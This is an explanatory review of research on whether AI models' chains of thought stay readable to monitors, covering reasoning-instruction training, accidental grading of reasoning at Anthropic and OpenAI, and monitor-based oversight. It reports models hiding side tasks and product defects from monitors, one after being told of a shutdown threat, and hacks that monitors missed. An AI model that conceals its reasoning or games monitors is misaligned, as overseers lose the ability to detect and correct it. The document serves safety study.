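A model can also learn to leave things out of its reasoning by imitating examples. Developers sometimes fine-tune new models on text that earlier ones wrote, including CoTs. If an earlier model used a hint without mentioning it in its CoT, the new model learns to make the same omission, even if neither model was ever rewarded for hiding anything.

Filtering the examples could make this worse. Suppose 1,000 examples include 50 hacks, and the CoT admits to 40 of them. If a developer removes every example whose CoT admits to a hack, 10 hacks will remain. The new model would train on fewer hacks, but all of them would have an innocent-looking CoT.

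Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* raises inheritance as a concern for OpenAI's models, some of which OpenAI fine-tuned on outputs from earlier ones. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, considers it very plausible that both inheritance and spillover affect monitorability more than the small amount of accidental CoT grading OpenAI found, though it has not measured this. A reader commented on the review that fine-tuning on CoTs might cause harm even if the earlier model was easy to monitor, because the new model could learn that its reasoning should look presentable.

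Researchers have measured related effects. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a small Llama model fine-tuned on a teacher model's reasoning attended to more of the same sentences as its teacher, which shows that a student can acquire some of the structure of a teacher's reasoning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes work by Cloud and colleagues in which a student picked up a teacher's trait from filtered text on unrelated subjects, including reasoning traces. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* uses similar evidence to argue that goals and values can pass from one model to the next through chains of thought despite filtering.

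None of these experiments measured whether a student leaves out what its teacher left out. A student probably copies at least some omissions on tasks like those in its examples, since fine-tuning trains it to copy. It might also leave other kinds of misbehaviour out of its reasoning, or pass the habit on to its own students, but this is conjecture. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites one experiment that repeated the training over several rounds. The seven traits in that experiment mostly faded or held steady, but omissions might behave differently.

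A model can learn to disguise its reasoning even without seeing examples of disguised reasoning. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Haskins and colleagues (2026) in which gpt-oss-120b played a customer-support agent. Fine-tuning on invented documents first taught the model to conceal product defects. Further documents then described a threat to shut the model down if a monitor reading its CoT found reasoning about concealment. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and no reward depended on the CoT. The resulting model denied a defect in 56% of the cases where there was one, compared with under 1% for the original model, and a monitor caught only 40% of the denials. After Anwar and colleagues trained it to write more informative CoTs, denials fell to 25% and the monitor caught 93% of them.

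## What happens when models are trained to follow instructions about how they reason?

A user can ask a model to reason in Chinese, number each sentence of its reasoning or avoid a certain word. These instructions come from the prompt rather than the reward. Most reasoning models ignore them most of the time, but training can make them comply more often. This might make their reasoning easier to audit, though a model that can shape its reasoning on request could also leave out what a monitor looks for.

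### How often models comply

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense, each with one instruction about the reasoning. There are six kinds of instruction, all of which software can check: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), use only capital letters, or use no commas.

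The best of six open models followed instructions about how to reason in about a quarter of its chains of thought, and the average was 15.6%. When the models had to apply the same instructions to reasoning in their visible answers, the average was 57.3%. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model ever produced JSON or wrote entirely in capitals. The models also complied less often on harder sets of questions. They complied more often when they were told they had failed and could try again, but every model still complied less than 45% of the time.

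Kwon and colleagues consider this a fault, because users can't rely on a model to show its work in a form they can check. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* takes the opposite view. The paper measures CoT controllability, which is how reliably a model follows instructions about the form or content of its own CoT. Its test suite, CoT-Control, has over 13,000 tasks with instructions such as avoiding a keyword that is relevant to the problem. Thirteen models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often noted in the CoT that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that a monitor was reading the CoT raised compliance only slightly. OpenAI inferred that these models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning from a monitor.

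That reassurance no longer applies to every leading model. The news site Forkast reports that controllability rose from 16.1% in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its CoT. The two models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison whether higher controllability caused the drop in disclosure.

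### Correcting the first mistake

Kwon and colleagues tried to improve compliance by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b on chains of thought edited to follow the instructions. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, but accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With more training, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (November 2026), Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues got much better results with Qwen3-32B, an open model.

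They argue that imitating a whole CoT teaches a model many incidental choices along with the one that matters. A reward for compliance has a different weakness, since it gives one score to the entire attempt and doesn't show where the attempt went wrong. Their method trains the model on only the few words that would have kept it on course:

1. The model attempts a problem that comes with a reasoning instruction.
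2. An editor finds the first place where the attempt breaks the instruction. For simple rules the editor is a script, and for others it is another language model, GPT-5.
3. The editor replaces the text at that point with a minimal correction, on average less than two tokens long.
4. The model continues from the corrected text, and the editor looks for the next violation. This repeats until the attempt complies. The researchers discard attempts that still fail after ten rounds.
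5. Training makes the corrections more probable.

In one example, a model is told to reason in Chinese and answer in English. It starts reasoning in English, so the editor replaces the opening with Chinese and keeps correcting the reasoning until the model continues in Chinese by itself. The model then writes its final answer in Chinese too, and the editor changes it to English.

For each correction, the training program tries to reduce

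loss = −log P(correction | all the text before it)

The loss is 6.9 if the model gives the Chinese opening a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 0.7 if the probability is 1 in 2. A second term discourages changes to how the model writes between corrections.

Yakovleva and colleagues tried two versions. The offline version collects corrections once, from the original model's attempts. The online version keeps collecting them during training, so they reflect the model's current mistakes. The table compares both with rewarding the model for compliance and with training it to imitate complete GPT-5 responses. All figures are percentages.

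| Test | Original model | Compliance reward | Imitating GPT-5 | Offline corrections | Online corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the six trained kinds of instruction | 13 | 64 | 92 | 87 | 97 |
| Follows unseen kinds of instruction | 2 | 30 | 63 | 68 | 34 |
| Correct answers on ReasonIF questions | 96 | 91 | 94 | 95 | 95 |
| Correct answers on olympiad-level mathematics | 61 | 60 | 43 | 57 | 59 |

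With the online version, the model followed the six kinds of instruction it was trained on almost perfectly and lost little accuracy. Imitating GPT-5 produced nearly the same compliance but lowered accuracy on the olympiad problems by 18 points. The researchers measured accuracy without the reasoning instructions, so the online results show that the model kept its ability, but not how well it solves a hard problem while obeying an instruction such as a tight word limit.

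The unseen instructions included comparing two approaches before choosing one, and marking off a draft answer with tags. The offline version did twice as well on these as the online one. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that once the online version had fixed the common mistakes, it trained mainly on those that remained within the six trained kinds of instruction, while the offline version kept training on the original model's full range of mistakes. The offline version's advantage also depended on the second term in the loss, without which compliance with unseen instructions was only 30%.

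The compliance reward is a form of CoT pressure, and like other rewards it can only reinforce behaviour that the model sometimes produces. The original model never produced valid JSON reasoning, so it still complied with that instruction 0% of the time after training. With online corrections it complied 95% of the time, because the editor supplied the behaviour that the model had never tried. Online corrections could presumably teach concealment too. If a developer had an editor cut incriminating sentences out of CoTs, the model could learn to omit them even if it would never have found that strategy through reinforcement learning.

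### Why so many chains of thought start with "Okay"

Models score low on these benchmarks partly because of how they begin their reasoning. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B start more than 99% of their CoTs with "Okay" and nearly all the rest with "Alright". They do much the same when told to write in capitals, so they usually break that instruction with their first word. Across four instructions that a model can break with its first word, about 98% of the failures happened at that word.

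The instructions made compliant openings more likely, but the total probability of all compliant openings stayed below 0.25% on average, so the researchers supplied the opening themselves. With one compliant token supplied, Qwen3-32B's score for numbering its sentences rose from 0 to 0.79, and its score for reasoning in Spanish rose from 0.04 to 0.88. Its score for writing in capitals reached only 0.19 after one token, but 0.98 after 64. These scores exclude the supplied text.

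Van Deventer and colleagues also tried banning "Okay" and "Alright" as the first word, leaving the model to choose another. Across eight kinds of instruction, the ban raised Qwen3-32B's average score from 0.08 to 0.25, and adding a worked example to the prompt raised it to 0.49. OLMo's average rose from 0.03 to 0.23 and then to 0.37. Neither change involved training, so the models already had much of the ability to follow these instructions.

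This weakens the reassurance that OpenAI took from low scores. A model can mislead a monitor without an unusual opening. For example, its CoT could start with "Okay, let's look at this function" and never mention the deleted test. A benchmark that mostly measures whether a model can avoid starting with "Okay" may underestimate how much control it has later in the CoT.

### Adding and leaving out

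Most of these instructions are format rules, which Kaufmann and colleagues' framework would class as orthogonal because the model can still describe its plan. A rule against mentioning an action would conflict with any task that requires that action. The same type of instruction can therefore be orthogonal or conflicting, depending on the task. For example, a ban on the word "uncertainty" is harmless in a physics problem, but a ban on the word "test" is harmful when the model is tampering with tests.

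Van Deventer and colleagues found signs that adding things to reasoning and leaving things out are separate skills. Supplying the first token barely affected how often Qwen3-32B avoided a forbidden word. Across twelve models, those that were good at adding one kind of text or style tended to be good at adding the others (an average correlation of 0.61), and those that could avoid a forbidden word also tended to be able to avoid "I" and "we" (0.74). The average correlation between adding and avoiding was −0.29.

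Some of that gap may arise because models openly discuss the instruction. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.91 for reasoning in Spanish but 0 for avoiding a word. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh (2026) found that models in the Qwen3.5 family very often discuss their instructions, and a model that writes "I must not use the word 'overlap'" has already broken the rule. A low score for leaving things out could therefore reflect a habit of disclosure that would help a monitor.

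The correlations between these skills and monitorability are mixed. On a test of whether a monitor could identify the physics theorems a model had used, models better at adding to or restyling their reasoning were easier to monitor (correlations of 0.29 to 0.74), while models better at leaving things out of it were harder to monitor (−0.37 and −0.55). But all twelve models scored between 0.87 and 0.96 on that test, so small errors could change their ranking. On a test involving moral judgements, both groups of skills correlated with better monitorability.

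Even if the skills are separate in released models, training on one can improve the other. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh fine-tuned four open models on 240 examples each, using the ReasonIF instructions, none of which forbids a word. Average compliance on CoT-Control, which uses different instructions, rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, and avoiding words was among the skills that improved most. Because the models received so little training, they think it probably brought out an ability the models already had.

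Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*. They wanted models to keep private data out of the CoT because attackers can sometimes trick a model into repeating its hidden CoT. They trained models to reason in particular formats and styles, such as bullet points or the voice of Albert Einstein, using examples that contained no private data. They then gave the models confidential information and told them to keep it out of their reasoning. In a test with passwords, Qwen3-14B's leak rate in the CoT fell from 88% to 10%. Privacy improved significantly in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. However, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 45% to 28%.

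A developer therefore can't assume that training on harmless format rules will improve only harmless skills. The password result is good for privacy, but a model that can keep a password out of its CoT when told to may also be able to keep out other things.

Structured reasoning is easier to audit than long, rambling reasoning, but an auditor still has to check that it is correct. Yakovleva and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to draft an answer in its CoT, review the draft against the user's requirements and revise it if necessary. The model followed this procedure in 92% of responses. On prompts with one requirement of a kind it had trained on, it met the requirement 96% of the time, up from 85%. But of 631 drafts that broke a requirement, the model flagged and revised only 18%. Most of the other CoTs would still have contained a labelled review, but the review would have been wrong.

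Yakovleva and colleagues acknowledge that their method could also suppress reasoning that matters for safety. They point out that an operator would have to state the rule explicitly and obtain corrections that illustrate it, and that people could inspect both. This offers some protection against a developer suppressing such reasoning by accident, but it helps outsiders less, since they rarely see a company's training data.

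### From ability to inclination

A compliance score measures how well a model follows instructions about its reasoning, so it doesn't show what the model leaves out without being told to. In Yan and Hewitt's judging task, models rarely mentioned which company's model they were favouring, although no instruction told them to omit it. Conversely, a highly controllable model might describe every hack it attempts unless someone tells it not to. ReasonIF and CoT-Control contain no misbehaviour to conceal, so better scores on them can't show that instruction training causes concealment. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh state that they have not shown any loss of monitorability.

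Van Deventer and colleagues cite some evidence from Haskins and colleagues that more controllable models were more likely to obfuscate their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring. Skill at starting each sentence with a set word predicted obfuscation, but skill at changing between capitals and lower case did not.

Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) reported the most direct test so far in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on mathematical reasoning that another model had rewritten in the voices of various characters. Nothing in the examples involved monitors or concealment. The trained model became better at following other instructions about its CoT. The researchers then gave it prompts that contained a main task and a side task. A monitor that knew only about the main task had to tell from the CoT whether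 the model was also doing the side task.

The average g-mean² was 0.94 for the original model and 0.68 for the trained model, even though the trained model had not been instructed to hide anything. When instructed to hide the side task, the trained model scored 0.22, slightly worse than random guessing, while the same instruction had relatively little effect on the original model. The trained model often completed the side task without mentioning it in the CoT. Its CoTs were also shorter, but the difference between the models remained when the researchers compared CoTs of similar length.

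On physics side tasks, training reduced the model's monitorability less when it needed a CoT. Its score was 0.07 below the original model's on tasks it had to work out in writing, and 0.16 below on tasks it could solve without a CoT. In tests with hints, asking the model to identify what had influenced its answer brought monitorability back to about the original level on one set of questions and above it on another. The loss was therefore at least partly a change in what the model wrote by default, and a developer could reverse some of it with a prompt, though this may work less well if the model has a reason to ignore the prompt.

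Yong and colleagues' results show that harmless-looking training on reasoning can make a CoT less revealing, but they don't yet show that the model's added control over its reasoning is the cause. Each training example contained a single mathematics problem, so the model may have learned to write only about the main task. Fine-tuning another copy on the same reasoning without the characters would help to separate these explanations. The side task was also part of the user's request, so the model was following instructions when it did the task, and it may have left the task out of the CoT only to be brief.

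A stronger experiment would start with a model that cheats without being asked to, such as one trained on coding tasks with a flawed reward, and whose CoT usually reveals the cheating. Researchers would fine-tune one copy to follow format rules, a second to follow rules that forbid certain subjects, and a third on the same reasoning without instructions. They would then give every copy the same coding tasks, with no mention of monitors or hiding, and use hidden tests to count the hacks. If all three copies hacked equally often but a monitor caught fewer hacks by the first two, training them to follow instructions would have made them disclose real misbehaviour less often. Comparing the first two would show whether the kind of rule matters.

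The researchers could then penalise all three copies for incriminating CoTs, as OpenAI did. A more controllable model might conceal its hacks more often at first, giving training more concealed hacks to reinforce. In the earlier toy calculation, where a concealed hack earned 0.90 and honest work 0.35, starting with ten times as many concealed hacks would let them overtake honest work about four rounds sooner (ln 10 / 0.55 ≈ 4.2). If the three copies instead began concealing their hacks at about the same time, controllability scores would be a poor guide to the danger of penalising a CoT.

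## Has reasoning been graded by accident in released models, and did it matter?

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep the CoT from affecting the reward, but in 2026 both reported that graders could read it during the training of several released models. Nobody has shown that this taught a model to hide anything. But a rare effect probably wouldn't show up in the evidence, and outsiders know too little about the training to rule one out.

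### Three cases at Anthropic

The earliest of these cases involves Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) assessed the model's sabotage risk in a pilot report and asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the assessment. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic had exposed Opus 4's CoTs to oversight during training, apparently because it was unclear whether avoiding this was a priority. Redwood credits METR and Anthropic with clarifying what happened.

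In December of that year, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that describes the model and its safety tests. The paragraph clarified that the company had "continued" its practice of not training on the CoT, which is hard to reconcile with how Opus 4 was trained. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, is worded more carefully. It acknowledges that parts of the training process for earlier models could in principle have penalised unwanted content in the CoT, and states that Anthropic did not use those parts for Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

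The same card reports that, because of a technical error, the reward took the CoT into account in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. Though rare, the error affected episodes where it was more likely to matter. When a model reasons about a dangerous request, its CoT is more likely than usual to contain something a grader would mark down.

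Two months later Anthropic reported a much larger error affecting Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it had released only to selected customers. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the reward code could see the CoT in about 8% of episodes, at least 800 times the share in the first error. These episodes came from three kinds of task: using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of problems in science and mathematics.

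This second error had also affected Opus 4.6 and another released model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so February's figure of less than 0.01% covered only part of Opus 4.6's exposure. Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview, but Redwood has since applied it to all three models.

### Seeing the reasoning and grading it

A grader that can see the CoT doesn't necessarily base its reward on it. For example, a program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total will give the same reward whatever the CoT contains. In a comment on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, one reader argued that this probably applied to all of the exposed tasks, since what matters in office work or computer use is whether the model finished the job. If so, letting the graders see the CoT was careless but did no harm.

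Another reader replied that a grading model's instructions often include general rules of conduct as well as the task, and that even a grader asked only about task completion would mark down a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic's account gives this reply some support. In some cases the CoT went to preference models, which score a response by how good it seems rather than by a fixed test, and Anthropic accepts that this "would have applied some supervision". It doesn't say what share of the 8% these models graded, so the CoT could have been under pressure in anywhere from very few to most of the exposed episodes.

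Redwood proposes that a developer test for accidental grading by taking a random sample of attempts, altering only the CoT in each, and checking whether the reward changes. If a grader's scores vary when it scores the same attempt twice, the developer can compare the change with that variation. Some of the altered CoTs should contain a plan to cheat, because swapping one harmless passage for another would not reveal a grader whose scores change only when the CoT mentions cheating.

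A cruder check is for someone to read exactly what the grader received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

At a rate of 0.01%, the same check has a 1% chance of success, and a developer would need to check about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance. Redwood accepts that the first Opus 4.6 error was much harder to spot and suggests concentrating some of the checks on the most influential parts of training, such as the end.

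Redwood estimates that one person should have been able to notice the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours of work, and that building a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These estimates rest partly on Redwood's account of what went wrong inside Anthropic, which it describes as wild speculation. It imagines many teams building training tasks in parallel, with nobody responsible for checking that all of them kept the CoT away from the grader. But the arithmetic for the 8% error doesn't depend on this account. Almost any routine inspection would have found that error if the inspector knew the CoT was not supposed to be there.

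### Did Claude's reasoning change?

Anthropic does not know whether the larger error affected how Mythos Preview reasons. It thinks it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets, and has tests that bear on this.

The main evaluation is SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete a long task and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret side task in its reasoning in 74% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 did so in 26%. When Opus 4.6 wrote out its reasoning, it completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts, significantly more than earlier models. Without written reasoning, it succeeded in 16% of attempts, compared with 26% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 therefore improved only when it wrote out its reasoning, which suggests that it had changed what it wrote there and had not become stealthier in general.

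We would expect this pattern from CoT pressure, but it could have other causes. The February card suggests two, which match the inheritance and spillover described earlier. Anthropic had fine-tuned Opus 4.6 on reasoning by previous Claude models (inheritance), and Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote text resembling its private reasoning in replies to users, which graders were supposed to see (spillover). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks spillover matters more than the accidents. He guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their reasoning into the CoT than OpenAI's do, largely because Claude models don't distinguish strongly between their CoT and their output.

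The results for Mythos Preview are mixed. In SHADE-Arena attempts with long chains of thought, undetected success rose from about 0% to about 3.8%. On a similar private test that Anthropic considers closer to its own everyday use of the model, Mythos Preview performed slightly better or slightly worse than the previous Opus model, depending on the setting. In a third test, it was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a secret password from an investigating model that tried to extract it over a long conversation.

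None of these comparisons can isolate the error's effect. Opus 4.6 had the same error in its own training, so it can't serve as an unexposed baseline for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.5 might be a cleaner baseline, but it differs from the later models in many other ways. One of Redwood's readers wondered whether the models' control over their CoT differs between the three exposed kinds of task and software engineering. That comparison would be easy to run, but it would miss any effect that had spread from the exposed tasks to the others.

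Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 was hiding information in the wording of its CoT. It trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning from 11,000 mathematics transcripts and another on a paraphrase of that reasoning. Both did about equally well on a mathematics competition, and a similar test on Mythos Preview gave the same result. This is good evidence against a private code in mathematical reasoning, since paraphrasing would have destroyed most of it. It provides little evidence about omission, because a paraphrase also lacks whatever the original CoT left out.

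Redwood notes in Anthropic's favour that its risk report doesn't rely much on reading the CoT, and Anthropic writes there that it has little confidence in any leading model to give a complete picture of its reasoning. But the report does rely on Mythos Preview being bad at keeping secrets. Anthropic argues that if the model were consistently misaligned, it would probably have revealed this during testing, including in its CoT. Penalising what the CoT reveals gives a model practice at keeping secrets. Anthropic recognises this elsewhere in the report, where it chooses not to train the model against a CoT monitor to measure secret-keeping, because this would make the model unrealistically good at it.

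### OpenAI's disclosure

In its critique of Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping this kind of pressure off its models' CoTs. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same sort of mistake. The post by its staff, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, covers many models. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* (2026) reports that they include GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI had published its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) on 5 March, two months before the disclosure.

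OpenAI had shown a draft of the post to Redwood Research, whose published review describes the error and the investigation. The graders were language models that read a record of each attempt and gave it a score, which fed into the reward. The record given to some graders included the CoT. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found the problem when it built a system that automatically detects training on the CoT and applied it to past training runs.

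OpenAI then looked for damage in two places, the first being the grader. If reading the CoT had changed its scores, a grader given the CoT should disagree with a grader not given it. They sometimes disagreed, but about as often as two graders that had slightly different prompts and no CoT.

OpenAI also checked the trained model. It tracked the monitorability score from its earlier suite of tests, which stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it also repeated the training and found no effect on the score. This is stronger evidence than a steady score during a single run, where another part of training could have raised monitorability while the grader lowered it. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

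OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately rewarded certain properties of the CoT, such as sounding more confident, to see how much training it took to change them. Various amounts of training failed to do so. All but one of these experiments applied the reward to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI tried, but points out that training may change different properties at very different speeds. A model that rarely mentions a misaligned goal might stop mentioning it long before its general tone of confidence shifted.

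### A change too rare to measure

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusions. It estimated that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accidental grading would otherwise have raised about deploying these models. This figure is a personal judgement, not a calculation.

The remaining concern is mostly about disclosures that were rare to begin with. Redwood gives a chance of about 3%, with a question mark, that the accident led these models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or other worrying things in their CoTs. To show that OpenAI's evidence is compatible with this, it describes a hypothetical case. Suppose that in 0.1% of the attempts scored by the affected grader, the CoT refers to a misaligned goal, and that the grader marks down those attempts and no others. The share of all attempts affected is then

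0.1% × 1.5% = 0.0015%

or 1.5 in 100,000. The review prints this product as 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too large. The printed figure would be right if 1% of the CoTs mentioned the goal, and a footnote in the review does use 1%.

Whether such a small share could matter depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood calls this the most important fact missing from the post. It guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens in total. If each attempt averaged 100,000 tokens (an invented figure), the numbers would be:

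| Attempts | Share of the run | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100,000,000 |
| Scored by the affected grader | 1.5% | 1,500,000 |
| Also mentioning a misaligned goal | 0.0015% | 1,500 |

These 1,500 attempts would contain 150 million tokens. Redwood's footnote gives 1.5 billion tokens because of the 1%. Redwood argues that even the scaled-down pressure could exceed the pressure used in almost all published research on how fast training damages monitorability. This is less clear with the corrected figure, though 1,500 penalties aimed at one habit are still a lot.

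A model may also need less training to suppress a habit than to learn to conceal a hack, since it doesn't have to find a rare alternative first. Here, the model already leaves the goal unmentioned in 99.9% of attempts. If 15 attempts in a group of 16 earn the same reward and the last earns less because it mentions the goal, DeepSeek's formula gives that attempt an advantage of −3.87, however small the penalty. Rewards usually vary for other reasons too, which would weaken the effect, and OpenAI may use a different formula.

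OpenAI's checks would have little chance of detecting any of this. Redwood thinks that two graders with slightly different prompts might plausibly disagree 3% of the time, in which case the comparison couldn't detect an extra 1%, let alone 0.1%. The monitorability score wouldn't change either if the CoT otherwise stayed the same. Redwood said it would help to know how much the CoT changes the reward on average, relative to the overall variation in rewards, and asked for further experiments on properties closer to the ones it worries about. The check it proposed to Anthropic would also work here. OpenAI could add a sentence about a misaligned goal to a few hundred ordinary CoTs and see whether the affected grader lowers their scores. Every test case would contain the disclosure, so its rarity in training wouldn't matter.

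OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the hypothetical case unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. They may well be right. Redwood suggests that OpenAI staff, or models assigned to look for anomalies, may have read enough attempts to notice if 1 in 1,000 mentioned a frightening goal. How reassuring this is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. Redwood considers OpenAI's post very reasonable if its gaps have innocent explanations, somewhat weaker if one ignores claims made without evidence, and "absolutely not convincing" if one assumes OpenAI chose what to report to persuade readers. OpenAI edited the post to answer the most important questions Redwood raised, which counts against the last assumption.

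Even in the hypothetical case, a monitor could still be useful. Redwood expects that the CoT would still usually reveal an attempt to do something damaging, because the training had suppressed only idle mentions of the goal. The greater problem would be that, without those mentions, researchers might not realise the model was misaligned and might train its successors on its outputs.

### The August report

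Anthropic's next risk report disclosed a further case. The report appeared on 14 August 2026 and covers events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The CoT had leaked into the reward calculation in an estimated 2.7% of episodes for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to a news item on the brokerage site Webull. Anthropic describes this as a lower bound, so the true figure could be higher by an unknown amount, which makes the fall from 8% less impressive than it looks.

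The report also raised Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". The leak may not have been the reason, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, attributes the higher rating to general uncertainty about Anthropic's argument. That argument starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, partly because they do badly on tests of keeping things out of their CoT. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. It therefore has more reason than it did in April to care whether training has been teaching its models to leave things out of their CoT.

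Mowshowitz sums up the section on the leak by saying that the CoT was exposed to grading pressure "Quite a Lot", but the report slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected the company to disclose them all.

Anthropic's new controls aim to bring the leak below 0.1% of episodes, which would be a large improvement on 2.7%. But a percentage of episodes is a crude target, because the harm depends on what the graders read and how they react. The first error in Opus 4.6, which included a late run of misuse-related reports, could have affected almost ten times as many episodes and still met the target.

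## What does this mean for oversight that relies on monitors?

Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor unreliable at detecting misbehaviour. When OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor flagged it, the monitor missed nearly all of the cheating that remained. The researchers knew this only because they had another way to count the hacks. Developers rely heavily on monitors. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a "core pillar" of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. A developer therefore needs some evidence about the model that training has not shaped, and each way of getting it has a drawback.

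### Keeping evidence out of training

The simplest option is to leave the CoT ungraded. The developer gives up any improvement grading might have brought and accepts reasoning that may be offensive, rambling or in mixed languages. It must also keep the CoT away from every grader, which Anthropic and OpenAI both failed to do.

Training can still influence the CoT even if no grader ever sees it. Mowshowitz quotes a fable by the researcher davidad, in which Frog stops the training signal from reaching the CoT and Toad replies that there is still selection pressure. OpenAI raised the possibility that this happens when developers repair training tasks in which a CoT monitor has found a hack. Suppose a set of tasks contains 100 loopholes, and the model writes about its plan when it uses 90 of them but not when it uses the other 10. Closing the 90 is worth doing, but any hacking in the next run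 will then come from the 10 that the monitor can't find, so the number of alarms will fall by more than the amount of hacking. OpenAI had seen no evidence of this effect when it raised the possibility.

Showing the reasoning to users who want to see it creates another problem. Korbak and colleagues point out that this lets users report worrying passages but also puts pressure on the company to train the CoT to look safe. If the people who rate answers can see the CoT, their ratings may reflect it, and a reward model trained on those ratings can pass on the pressure even if it is never given a CoT. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation either way.

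OpenAI's suggestion of a separate summary avoids much of this, because the company can train the summariser however it likes. Mowshowitz proposes a version that hides less, in which the summariser passes on the full CoT whenever it is safe to show and otherwise gives what information it can. Using a summariser takes some extra computation and reduces outside scrutiny, because a summary written to be presentable is poor evidence of what the model was planning. Users and independent researchers therefore have to trust whoever holds the original CoT.

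A developer that wants to train against a monitor can keep a different one out of training. How long the second monitor stays reliable depends on how often anyone acts on its results. Mowshowitz calls the "bits of optimization pressure" from a detection technique precious, and one can literally count them. An on-or-off alarm gives at most one bit of information for each attempt, so a training run that uses it on 100,000 attempts can receive up to 100,000 bits about what the monitor misses. Using the alarm only to choose the best of eight finished runs gives the developer at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

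Three bits can still do harm if they are misleading. In Zhou and Tao's experiment, a developer who chose the run with the lowest average monitor score among those with a single cut would have ended up with the one that hacked 93% of the time. That monitor had been used in training, but one kept out of training could mislead in the same way if it had the same blind spots. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, training against one judge made three others much less accurate, which suggests that the judges largely shared their blind spots.

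Checking what the model did, without relying on any monitor, gives better evidence and can also show how good the monitor is. Suppose a monitor flags 40 of 1,000 attempts, and 36 of those turn out to be hacks. Experts then examine 200 of the 960 unflagged attempts, chosen at random, and find 10 more hacks. This implies about 48 missed hacks among all 960, so

detection rate ≈ 36 / (36 + 48) ≈ 43%

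Those 200 checks take 100 hours of expert time, at half an hour each. If the work is so difficult that the experts also miss some of the sabotage, the estimate will make the monitor look more reliable than it is. And if the developer feeds the experts' findings back into the reward, the audit becomes another grader that the model is trained against.

Developers can also use alarms without training on them, by discarding flagged answers and having the model try again. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can work here if retrying takes few resources. With a false alarm rate of 10%, honest work needs only 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 attempts on average. However, this kind of filtering leaves the model as inclined to cheat as before, and Mowshowitz reports that it did not help much when OpenAI tried it.

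### What companies have committed to

OpenAI followed its own advice when it released the open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company put no direct optimisation pressure on either model's CoT, so that developers and researchers could monitor it. The card advises developers to filter or summarise the CoT before showing it to users.

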